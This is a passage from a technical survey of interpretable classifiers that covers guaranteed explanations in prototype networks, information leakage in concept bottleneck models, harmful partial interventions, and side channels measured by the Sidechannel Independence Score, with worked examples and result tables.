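These facts about cells rely on Euclidean distance, which many newer networks have replaced. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several of them. TesNet uses cosine similarity, which does not obey the triangle inequality, but the angle between two vectors does. If a cell is 20° from the head prototype, and the head prototype is 70° from the wing prototype, the cell is between 50° and 90° from the wing prototype, so its cosine similarity to that prototype is between 0 and 0.64. In PIP-Net, a cell's scores for all prototypes add up to 1, so a cell that scores 0.9 for one prototype can score at most 0.1 for any other.

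The table shows how many prototypes the simpler algorithm needed on average. The Gaussian network is a ProtoPNet whose prototypes have a spread as well as a position.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |

Soria and colleagues also tried a method designed for PIP-Net's final layer, which has no negative weights and many zeros. It starts with the prototypes that have a nonzero weight for the predicted class, since the others cannot change that class's score. This shortened the explanations to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets, but on birds it needed 28% of all prototypes, compared with 2% for the simpler algorithm.

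They conclude that networks with sparse, non-negative final layers are best suited to guaranteed explanations, and say that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on every collection. The pets collection is an exception, since TesNet needed only 4.4% of its roughly 370 prototypes there. PIP-Net needed an average of 18 prototypes for birds, but the standard deviation was 38, so some photographs need far more. The cell-fact methods ran out of time on birds for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

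### Readable or guaranteed

Soria and colleagues concede that explanations this long are arguably unreadable, but they regard this as a finding about the networks, not a flaw in the method. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) aim for at most five items per explanation, because psychologists estimate that people can consider about seven things at once, give or take two. For a correctly classified bird, a ProtoPNet explanation with a guarantee contains about 217 prototypes, while a five-prototype explanation has no guarantee.

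I think an explanation without a guarantee can still help a user who wants to know what the network detected. A birdwatcher who says "it's a robin, look at the red breast" tells us something without ruling out every other bird with a red breast. But designers also defend ProtoPNet on the grounds that anyone can check its sum, which isn't possible when the explanation leaves out most of the terms.

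Adding one line to the display with the total points from all hidden prototypes would partly solve this problem. In the worked example, the line would read "all others: 0 for A, 3.5 for B". The reader could then confirm that A beats B, but not what B's points stand for. The line would be less useful if it held most of the score. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case from InfoDisent, a method that adds prototypes to an already trained classifier. For one photograph, the four strongest prototypes supplied 30% of the class score and the other 764 supplied the rest.

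### Final layers with few weights

If each class has only a few prototypes with non-zero weights, the display can show them all. SIDE builds such a final layer from InfoDisent's. It treats negative weights as zero during training, then keeps only the largest weights, at a chosen average number per class. Deleting the others alone sharply reduces accuracy, so the network trains further to adapt to the remaining weights.

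On birds, with a ResNet-50 encoder, SIDE used 6.3 prototypes per prediction and was 82.7% accurate, while InfoDisent used 2,048 and was 83.0% accurate. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, SIDE was more accurate than InfoDisent (82.6% against 81.4%) and used 8.6 prototypes instead of 768. The same encoder without prototypes was 83.4% accurate.

Such a list accounts for every point the predicted class received but doesn't necessarily explain why that class won. In the worked example, which already has a sparse final layer, a user who sees the head and the branch knows where all of A's 5.5 points come from but not whether B has more. SIDE partly addresses this by giving each class a separate probability and displaying the prototypes of every class above 50%, so a strong competing class would appear too.

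Norrenbrock and colleagues' network, QPM, makes rivals easier to compare. It uses 50 features in total, each a single number for the whole image, and assigns exactly five to each class with a weight of 1. A class's score is the sum of its five features. Features that two classes share therefore cancel out:

A's lead over B = (features only A has) − (features only B has).

In QPM, for example, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes share four features and differ only in one for the head. Two numbers are enough to explain why one breed scored higher than the other, and no hidden weight can change the result. A reader can also use the explanation to predict mistakes. When a photograph of a Doberman didn't show its head, the network classified the dog as a Rottweiler.

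To build QPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues train an ordinary network, then use an optimisation program to choose the 50 features and assign them to classes. They then retrain the encoder with this assignment fixed. QPM reached 85.1% accuracy on birds and 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with 86.6% and 76.1% for the ordinary network. A method that limited each class to an average of five features without retraining the encoder scored 78.0% and 58.0%. Staying close to the ordinary network's accuracy therefore depends on letting the encoder adapt, so the unreadable component does some of what the weights did before.

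Norrenbrock and colleagues warn that sparsity can also make an explanation empty. If a network has many features and each class uses only a few, a feature can become a detector for one class. An explanation such as "It is a wren because the wren feature is active" is then short and accurate but explains nothing. They report that some of PIP-Net's features had 99% of their activation on a single class. The average was about 24% for birds and 37% for cars, so the problem affects only some of its features. QPM's average for birds was 3%, because 200 species have to share 50 features.

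But sharing doesn't make the features readable. Norrenbrock and colleagues did not measure whether each feature matches a human concept, and they expect some still respond to several different things.

### Showing the right prototypes

A short list can also contain the wrong prototypes. In the worked example, ranking by similarity puts the branch above the wing, although the branch contributes 1.5 points and the wing 2.0. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found this flaw in networks that classify text by comparing it with stored examples. Two such networks, proto-lm and ProtoTEx, rank prototypes by closeness alone and ignore the weights in the final layer, although their designers claim to show the most influential prototypes.

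The other flaw is that the displayed text plays no part in the prediction. These networks lack ProtoPNet's projection step, so their prototypes are vectors that need not match any training text, and the user sees whichever training text is closest. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed text in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two text datasets, and it was always above zero. A nonzero distance is almost inevitable without projection, so the result confirms the flaw but doesn't show how badly it misleads users.

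An earlier test in the proto-lm paper missed the problem. The paper removed prototypes from the final layer and took the resulting change in the prediction as evidence of faithfulness. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that the test examined the prototype vectors, whereas users read the training texts.

The repair by Koulogeorge and colleagues ranks prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight, allows no negative weights, and moves each prototype onto the nearest training text after training. On average, accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for a third network, ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. They call the losses minor, but ProtoTEx's accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 63.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They suspect that ProtoTEx loses more accuracy because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes, so a prototype can be moved onto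 a text from the wrong class.

The ban on negative weights may be another reason. As described in its paper, ProtoTEx feeds raw distances into its final layer, so a prototype's score grows as the text becomes less like it. Closeness can then count in favour of a class only through a negative weight. Without negative weights, ranking prototypes by distance times weight will tend to put those unlike the text at the top, which does not faithfully show that "this looks like that". Banning negative weights therefore makes sense only for networks whose scores rise with similarity.

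Koulogeorge and colleagues say they know of no prototype networks for images that are unfaithful in these ways. ProtoPNet does have the projection step, but a display of its most similar prototypes ignores the weights, as such displays do in the text networks. Ranking prototypes by the points they add to the predicted class would fix that, but it would not show whether that class had to win. In the worked example, the wing and the tail have no weight for A, so they would come last, and the user would see all of the evidence for A before any of the evidence for B.

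## Extra information hidden in concept scores

Unlike prototypes, the inputs to a concept bottleneck model's final layer have names, so readers don't have to guess what they stand for. But each input is usually a continuous score, such as 0.95, which can carry information beyond the concept's meaning, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, A and B, that both have black wings. Since "black wings" is true of every bird, it can't help to identify the species. But the model gives the concept a score of 0.95 for every bird of species A and 0.75 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to "yes", so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. The final layer can still identify every bird by predicting A whenever the score is above 0.85. The user sees "black wings: yes" for both species and can't tell why the predictions differ.

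Leakage also breaks interventions. The usual way to mark a concept as present, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, is to set its score to the 95th percentile of all its scores. In this example, that is 0.95, species A's score. If a user correctly confirms that a bird of species B has black wings, the model changes its prediction from B to A. Confirming the concept for every bird would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

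*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. It may learn to store signs of spread in the score for grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

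### Two kinds of leakage

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. For the species Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information between a score S and the species is the uncertainty that the score removes:

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

In the example, knowing the true concept leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the species, so the mutual information between them is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Knowing the score leaves no uncertainty, so its mutual information with the species is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

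Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines both kinds of leakage this way. If Cᵢ is the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, the score leaks information about the class when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

and about another concept j when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The black-wings score can indicate both wing color and species. If species A has a hooked beak and species B does not, the score then also indicates beak shape.

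Parisini and colleagues turn these ideas into two measures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information about the class as a share of the class's entropy:

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)), averaged over all concepts.

Interconcept leakage measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the two true concepts do:

max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))), averaged over all pairs.

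Both range from 0 to 1, and the black-wings score has the highest possible concept-task leakage. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model learned the concept badly.

### How the extra information gets in

In joint training, where λ sets the weight of the concept error, storing class information in a concept score lowers the total error if it reduces the class error by more than λ times the concept error it adds. With the standard logarithmic loss, scoring species B at 0.75 instead of 0.95 adds about 0.12 to the average concept error. If the model has no other information about the species, the lower score can reduce the average class error by up to 0.69. The leak can therefore lower the total error for any λ below about 5.9. A smaller gap, such as 0.95 and 0.94, would add even less concept error, and a final layer with large enough weights could still separate the species.

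In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training and suggested training the concept predictor without the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found the same year, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, that this isn't enough to prevent leakage. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then had to predict from the two scores alone whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores had carried only information about the two concepts, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

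A continuous concept score carries extra information because it shows how close an image comes to having the concept. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score for "is a 4" partly reflects the digit's shape, even when none of the images is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with concepts defined at random, and the leakage increased with the number of random concepts.

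A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts and a class that was positive when at least two of them were true. A jointly trained model that had only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. When only one of the two known concepts is true, which happens half the time, the third determines the class, so the model must have stored information about the third in the scores for the other two. Each of these scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

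Parisini and colleagues add that an overly simple final layer can cause leakage. If the layer can't compute the class from the true concepts, training can compensate by changing the concept scores.

Concept predictors can also use the wrong part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to its concept. He also cites a 2025 finding by Raman and colleagues that concept scores may not depend on the part of the image where the concept appears. For example, a "hooked beak" score might depend on the wings. This isn't necessarily leakage, since the score may contain no extra information if wings and beaks go together in the data. But the explanation is then wrong about where the evidence came from, and the score may fail for a bird with an unusual combination of features.

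### Leakage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes. The models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, and both predicted the concepts and the class with 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true values and compared each model's accuracy with that of an identical final layer trained on the true concepts. The first model matched this benchmark, while the second fell 67 points short.

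Across eight test settings, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and was 0.72 for birds. Interconcept leakage usually correlated more weakly with the shortfall, and its correlation was statistically significant in five of the eight settings.

These measures can miss leakage because they are computed from only one or two scores at a time. Suppose species A and B both have black wings and long tails, and each of the two scores is 0.95 for half the birds and 0.75 for the rest. If the two scores are always equal for species A and always different for species B, together they identify the species. But neither score alone helps predict the species or the other score, so both measures would miss the leak.

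Researchers also disagree about the oracle impurity score, an older measure computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others. Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero even for models without leakage and had almost no correlation with the shortfall for skin lesions. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, it rose and fell fairly consistently with the amount of non-concept information in the model. Parisini and colleagues compared it with the effect of corrections, while *There Was Never a Bottleneck* compared it with the content of the scores.

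### Four models on the same task

*Measuring What Matters* compares leakage in four kinds of concept model. The models classify pictures of fictional robots into two types, using 12 concepts such as head shape. The concepts are deliberately incomplete. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat, but the models have concepts for only six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have feet of other shapes.

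The standard model passes one value per concept to its final layer. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector for each concept, which blends one vector for "present" with another for "absent". ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM learns how well images, concepts and classes fit together. The last column shows how accuracy on the robots selected for correction changed when the researchers replaced the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers.

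| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy | Change with own yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | −6.0 points |

The average concept score in the standard model contained extra information equal to about 5% of the class's entropy. CEM and ProbCBM had about twice as much and were also more accurate. These leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may not mean much.

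ECBM's near-zero leakage is misleading because its concept scores don't determine its predictions. Until a user corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the class directly from its encoding of the image, so the scores can't explain the prediction, even though they contain almost no extra information about the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* instead measured the model's whole internal representation, using pictures of 3D shapes. The representation removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colours, which were not among ECBM's concepts, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network without concepts.

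The standard model shows the opposite problem. Its scores contained extra information, but replacing them with yes-or-no answers changed nothing because the researchers had trained its final layer on true concept values. The leakage measures therefore can't establish whether the final layer uses the extra information in the scores, which requires a separate test.

### Binary scores and independent training

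The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. In the black-wings example, both species then get a 1 and the leak disappears. Parisini and colleagues combined rounding with independent training, in which the final layer learns from the true concept values. Both leakage measures were close to zero on every dataset they tested.

The claim that such models have no leakage by definition seems too strong. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about an image. A binary concept predictor can also leak through its mistakes, for example if it misses black wings only in species B. Independent training at least prevents the final layer from learning to use such patterns.

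Both remedies reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. Koh and colleagues' independent model was less accurate on birds than their joint one. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts on the same bird photographs and found that independently trained models lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. He concludes that some leakage is worth keeping in such cases.

Making the concept scores uncorrelated with each other can also leave extra information in them, because two uncorrelated quantities can still reveal a lot about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which makes the scores uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from the parts of the model assigned to the others.

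### Penalising extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck* proposes a training penalty instead. Ordinary training requires each concept's representation to contain the concept but doesn't forbid anything else. The new model, MCBM, also tries to minimise

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

where Zⱼ is the representation of concept j and X is the image. This is the information about the image that remains in the representation once the true concept is known.

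For yes-or-no concepts, the model pulls the representation towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance from that target. It also adds random noise, which hides small differences. On the log-odds scale, the black-wings scores of 0.95 and 0.75 become 2.94 and 1.10. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.004 and 3.6, so the penalty pushes species B's score towards species A's.

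The table compares a standard model with MCBM at the strongest penalty. Leftover information is the proportion by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about unlisted properties, beyond what the true concepts already reveal.

| Images | Leftover information, standard | Leftover information, MCBM | Class accuracy, standard | Class accuracy, MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
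| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday classes) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows show how much a standard model can depend on leakage. Its concepts gave little information about an object's shape, yet the model identified the shape almost perfectly. Without the extra information, accuracy fell by 70 points or more. The researchers argue that this loss is not a drawback, because the concepts never supported the higher accuracy. I think they are right about the explanation, but the loss still matters to a user who needs correct predictions.

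On real photographs, the penalty lowers accuracy less but also removes less of the leftover information. Almost all the leftover information remained on CIFAR-10, and the reduction for birds was within the reported uncertainty. A medium penalty left bird accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.4%, and lowered leftover information to 2.8%. Concept accuracy fell only slightly even at the strongest penalty, from 96.3% to 95.8% for birds. In practice, developers have to choose the penalty's strength without knowing which unlisted properties the model has stored.

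### When correcting some concepts makes predictions worse

A user is unlikely to check all 112 concepts in a bird model, so most interventions correct only a few. Such partial corrections can make a prediction worse even if each one is right. Suppose species A starts with a lead of 1 over species B, "black wings" adds 3 to that lead, and "hooked beak" subtracts 3. A bird of species A has neither feature, but the model wrongly detects both. The errors cancel out, and A still leads by 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If the user corrects only the wings, the lead becomes −3 + 1 = −2 and the model switches to B. Correcting the beak too brings the lead back to 1.

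This example involves no leakage, but leakage can cause the same problem in another way. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied models whose final layer also receives unnamed information from the image. The layer learns how this information and the concept scores usually occur together, including the typical mistakes in the scores. Correcting a score leaves the unnamed information unchanged, so the layer may receive a combination that did not occur in training.

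They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average class error after correcting S − average class error before any correction,

with the error measured by the training loss. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The unnamed information should include everything about the class that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information should stay in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. For any amount of harm, they can construct a case that meets the second condition exactly and comes as close as desired to meeting the first.

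They then trained models on birds with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. The corrections did more harm when the concepts left more of the class unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended one remedy, which is to train the model to predict well after all concepts are set to their true values. This reduced the average harm of a full correction from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every concept helped slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error still rose above its starting level at some point.

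Verghese and colleagues added a second training term that penalises any correction that increases the error:

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it).

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average worst harm along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Class accuracy stayed at about 78%. The concept scores were slightly less accurate than those of a model trained without either term.

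The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any increase in the average error as harmful, however small. But an average can hide large harm to individual predictions. The random orders may also differ from the ones an expert would choose.

*Measuring What Matters* reports some much larger losses. The researchers trained one model on skin lesions with concepts that doctors had labelled, and another with labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They then replaced the models' concept predictions with the true values.

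| Concept labels | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 2 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 68.8% |

The two models were about equally accurate before any corrections. In the model with CLIP's labels, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, and correcting all of them only brought it back to about where it started. The robot experiments suggest that leakage is largely responsible for the drop. In those experiments, a similar model with CLIP's labels lost 14.7 points when the researchers supplied the true concept values. It still lost 11.3 points when they supplied the model's own yes-or-no answers, which corrected nothing.

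## Side channels that bypass the named concepts

Leakage is a by-product of training, but some designers deliberately add a side channel, a separate path that carries unnamed information to the final layer. This information is usually a set of numbers that the encoder computes from the image and that training does not tie to any concept. Designers add the channel because the list of named concepts is often incomplete.

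Verghese and colleagues call a list of concepts C incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the class Y remains even if every concept value is known. If two species have the same value for every listed concept, a side channel can carry a difference that the list omits, such as leg length.

The alternative to a side channel is a longer list of concepts, but every new concept needs labels. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a complete list can be difficult to construct and that reliable labels can take substantial effort. A side channel avoids this work, but part of the prediction then comes from numbers that nobody can interpret.

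### Three parts and two kinds of readability

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that existing models with side channels share one general layout. A concept predictor turns the image x into concepts c, a side-channel predictor turns the same image into unnamed information z, and a task predictor combines the two into a class y:

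p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z), summed over all values of c and z.

The formula averages the task predictor's output over every possible c and z, weighted by their probabilities. Many models compute just one value of each, so the sum has a single term. The table shows how five architectures fit the layout.

| Model | What the side channel carries | What the task predictor does | Is that step readable? |
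|---|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector | Feeds the concepts and the vector into a neural network | No |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Blends each pair according to the concept score, then applies a neural network | No |
| Hybrid post-hoc model | A single score | Adds it to a score computed from the concepts, for example by a linear layer | Yes |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | The choice of one rule from a learned list | Applies that rule to the concepts | Yes |
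| Deep Concept Reasoner | A rule written for this image | Applies that rule to the concepts | Yes |

The last column shows what Debot and Marra call functional interpretability, which a model has if a person can read the function that turns the concepts and the side channel into a class. Representation interpretability concerns the inputs to that function. A prediction has it only if it comes entirely from units that people can interpret, which in these models are the concepts.

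Debot and Marra use a one-neuron side channel to show the difference between understanding a model's inputs and understanding how it combines them. Suppose the neuron contains the class label, and a linear layer gives it a weight of 10 and every concept a weight of 0. The layer is perfectly readable, but a user learns only that the class depends on an unnamed number. In the opposite case, the neuron always has the same value and a neural network combines the concepts. All the inputs that vary between images then have names, but nobody can follow how the network combines them.

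By this definition, a concept bottleneck model without a side channel is fully representation-interpretable. Debot and Marra add the condition that its designers have prevented leakage inside the concept scores.

A side channel can look readable and still fail the definition. For an image that contains all five of a model's concepts, the Deep Concept Reasoner might generate the rule "class A if all five concepts are present". A user can check that this rule gives A. But "class A if the first two are present" would have given the same answer, and so would "always class A", which doesn't use the concepts at all. The user can't see why the network generated this rule instead of one of the others.

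### Replacing the side channel with a constant

To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it in two modes. The default mode is the normal calculation. In bottleneck mode, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, so only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of images for which the two modes predict the same class:

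SIS = (images with the same prediction in both modes) / (all images).

Their text at one point describes the score as how often the prediction changes, but the formula counts how often the prediction stays the same. A high score therefore means little dependence on the side channel.

The lowest realistic score can be above zero. In the example where one neuron encodes the class label, holding that neuron constant makes the model predict the same class for every image. With two equally common classes, this constant prediction matches the default prediction half the time, so a model that completely ignores its concepts still scores 50%. With 200 equally common classes, it would score 0.5%.

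An earlier test, from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), inserts random values into either the side channel or the concepts. If the concepts are complete and the model uses them properly, random side-channel values should not lower its performance, while random concept values should reduce it to near chance.

SIS compares individual predictions, which is stricter than comparing overall accuracy. If the default mode is right on a share A of the images and bottleneck mode on a share B, then

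A + B − 1 ≤ SIS ≤ 1 − |A − B|.

A model that is 80% accurate both with and without its side channel may give the same answer in both modes on as few as 60% of the images, because it can be wrong about different images in each. A tester who looked only at accuracy would see no effect. Accuracy also sets an upper limit on agreement, so a model that is 90% accurate with its side channel and 70% accurate without it can give the same answer in both modes on at most 80% of the images.

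### When the concepts are complete but the final layer is too simple

A model may need its side channel even when its list of concepts is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no concepts is true, a function known as XOR. The two concepts determine the class, but a linear layer can't compute it from them.

Suppose the layer predicts "positive" when a·c₁ + b·c₂ + t is above zero. To get all four combinations right, it would need

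- t ≤ 0 and a + b + t ≤ 0 for the two negative cases, which add up to a + b + 2t ≤ 0;
- a + t > 0 and b + t > 0 for the two positive cases, which add up to a + b + 2t > 0.

The two sums can't both be true, so the layer gets at most three of the four cases right. Holding the side channel constant doesn't help, because a constant input only changes t. If the four combinations are equally common, bottleneck mode is at most 75% accurate. If a model's default mode is always right, its two modes agree only when bottleneck mode is right, so its SIS is also at most 75%.

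The actual score depends on the constant. Suppose the two concepts are black wings and a hooked beak, the side channel z is 1 when a bird has both and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts "positive" when

(black wings) + (hooked beak) − 3z − 0.5

is above zero. The table compares the default scores with those for two possible constants, 0 and the average value of z, which is 0.25.

| Black wings | Hooked beak | Default mode | z fixed at 0 | z fixed at 0.25 |
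|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The default mode is right in all four cases. Fixing z at 0 changes the sign of the score only in the last row, so SIS is 75%. Fixing z at its average changes the sign in the last three rows, so the same model's SIS is 25%.

A neural network task predictor would not need the side channel here, because it can compute XOR from the two concepts. Debot and Marra conclude that, at the same accuracy on such a task, a model with a simple, readable final layer has to rely more on its unreadable side channel than one with a neural network in its place.

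### How precise the score is

SIS is an estimate from a finite set of test images. Debot and Marra calculate its uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average from n independent images is likely to be from the true value:

probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

As an example, they give a score of 60% on 1,000 images and a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality gives a wider one. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

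ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. For an error of 2 points, the right-hand side is about 0.90, which guarantees only 10% confidence. An interval of ±2 points at 95% confidence would take about 4,600 images.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative interval because it holds whatever the true score is. The usual normal approximation gives about ±3.0 points, which is still wider than the printed interval. Neither calculation covers images from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, where the model may use its side channel more or less.

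### Scores with and without a penalty

Debot and Marra tested every architecture in the first table except the hybrid post-hoc model, plus a linear residual model, which is a concept residual model with a linear layer as its task predictor. One task used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models had to predict three of its labels ("male", "young" and "attractive") using the others, such as "blond hair", as concepts, which are not sufficient to determine the three labels. In the other task, MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as a concept. Debot and Marra rounded the concept predictions to yes or no to prevent leakage inside the scores.

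The models trained only for accuracy had low scores, so they depended substantially on their side channels. This was true even on MNIST-Addition for models with a neural network as task predictor, which could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. Ordinary training doesn't favor the named concepts over a side channel if both reduce the error equally well.

The remedy is a training penalty on the difference between the two modes:

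total loss = class error + α × concept error + β × (difference between the two modes' probabilities).

A larger β makes the model rely less on its side channel. Under the penalty, the models with neural task predictors reached high accuracy on MNIST-Addition without using the side channel. On CelebA, developers had to choose how much accuracy to give up to reduce reliance on it. The penalty also made the models respond more strongly when the researchers corrected concepts.

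Models with simple task predictors did much worse on MNIST-Addition. They were either very accurate and almost completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. For the linear residual model, the reason is the same as for XOR. A sum of 7 can come from 0 and 7 or from 7 and 0, but not from 0 and 0 or 7 and 7. No weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the first two pairs from the last two.

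Part of this limit comes from how the model makes its decision. It has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. If the highest score won instead, as in ProtoPNet, a linear layer could add any two digits a and b by giving each possible sum k the score

k × (a + b) − k²/2,

which is highest when k = a + b. For 3 and 4, the score is 24.5 for a sum of 7 and 24 for both 6 and 8. So a readable layer can make a side channel necessary under one decision rule and unnecessary under another.

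The Concept Memory Reasoner can in principle represent more complex functions because it learns several rules, but training failed to find good ones. When Debot and Marra kept its readable task predictor but gave it rules from a decision tree and let it learn three more, the model became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its unreadable side channel.

The comparison between models with and without the penalty isn't quite fair. Models trained with the penalty learn the constant for bottleneck mode during training. For models trained without it, Debot and Marra average over the training images, using the average vector when the side channel consists of vectors. As in the XOR example, a poorly suited constant can lower a model's score considerably, so some of the measured improvement may come from a better constant. But the improved response to corrections suggests that the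 penalty also changes the models themselves.

### Encouraging the model to use its concepts

Other methods try to make the model use the concepts more, instead of penalising it for using the side channel. Debot and Marra tested two of them with the concept residual model on CelebA. Dropout sets the whole side channel to zero for randomly chosen batches of training images, so the model has to learn to predict the class without it. The other method, which they call "detach", adds a score from the concepts to a score from the side channel and trains the concept part to predict the class by itself.

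Dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and "detach" raised it only slightly. This fits how the methods work, since both train the concepts to predict as much as they can but let the model use the side channel whenever it is available. If the concepts support 75% accuracy and the side channel supplies the other 25 points, dropout does not push the model to give up those points. The SIS penalty does, because every prediction that changes between the two modes increases the loss.

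Debot and Marra also inspected the weights of the linear residual model for the class "young". Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed neurons in the side channel. With it, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". The best accuracy was almost the same with the penalty (84.75%) as without it (84.94%).

That is a very small loss, but the weights are weaker evidence than the scores. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 50 adds as much to the sum as a concept with a weight of 5 and a value of 1. Since nothing fixes the scale of the side-channel neurons, a model could have small weights on them and still depend on them heavily. Multiplying each weight by how much its input varies across images would give a better comparison.

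### What agreement between predictions misses

SIS counts a prediction as unchanged even if the model becomes much less certain of it. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability that a skin lesion is malignant, and 51% once the side channel is fixed. Both modes predict "malignant", so the image counts as evidence of independence, although the concepts alone barely favour that class. A doctor who operates only above 90% would operate in the first case but not the second. Conversely, a change from 51% to 49% counts as a complete disagreement.

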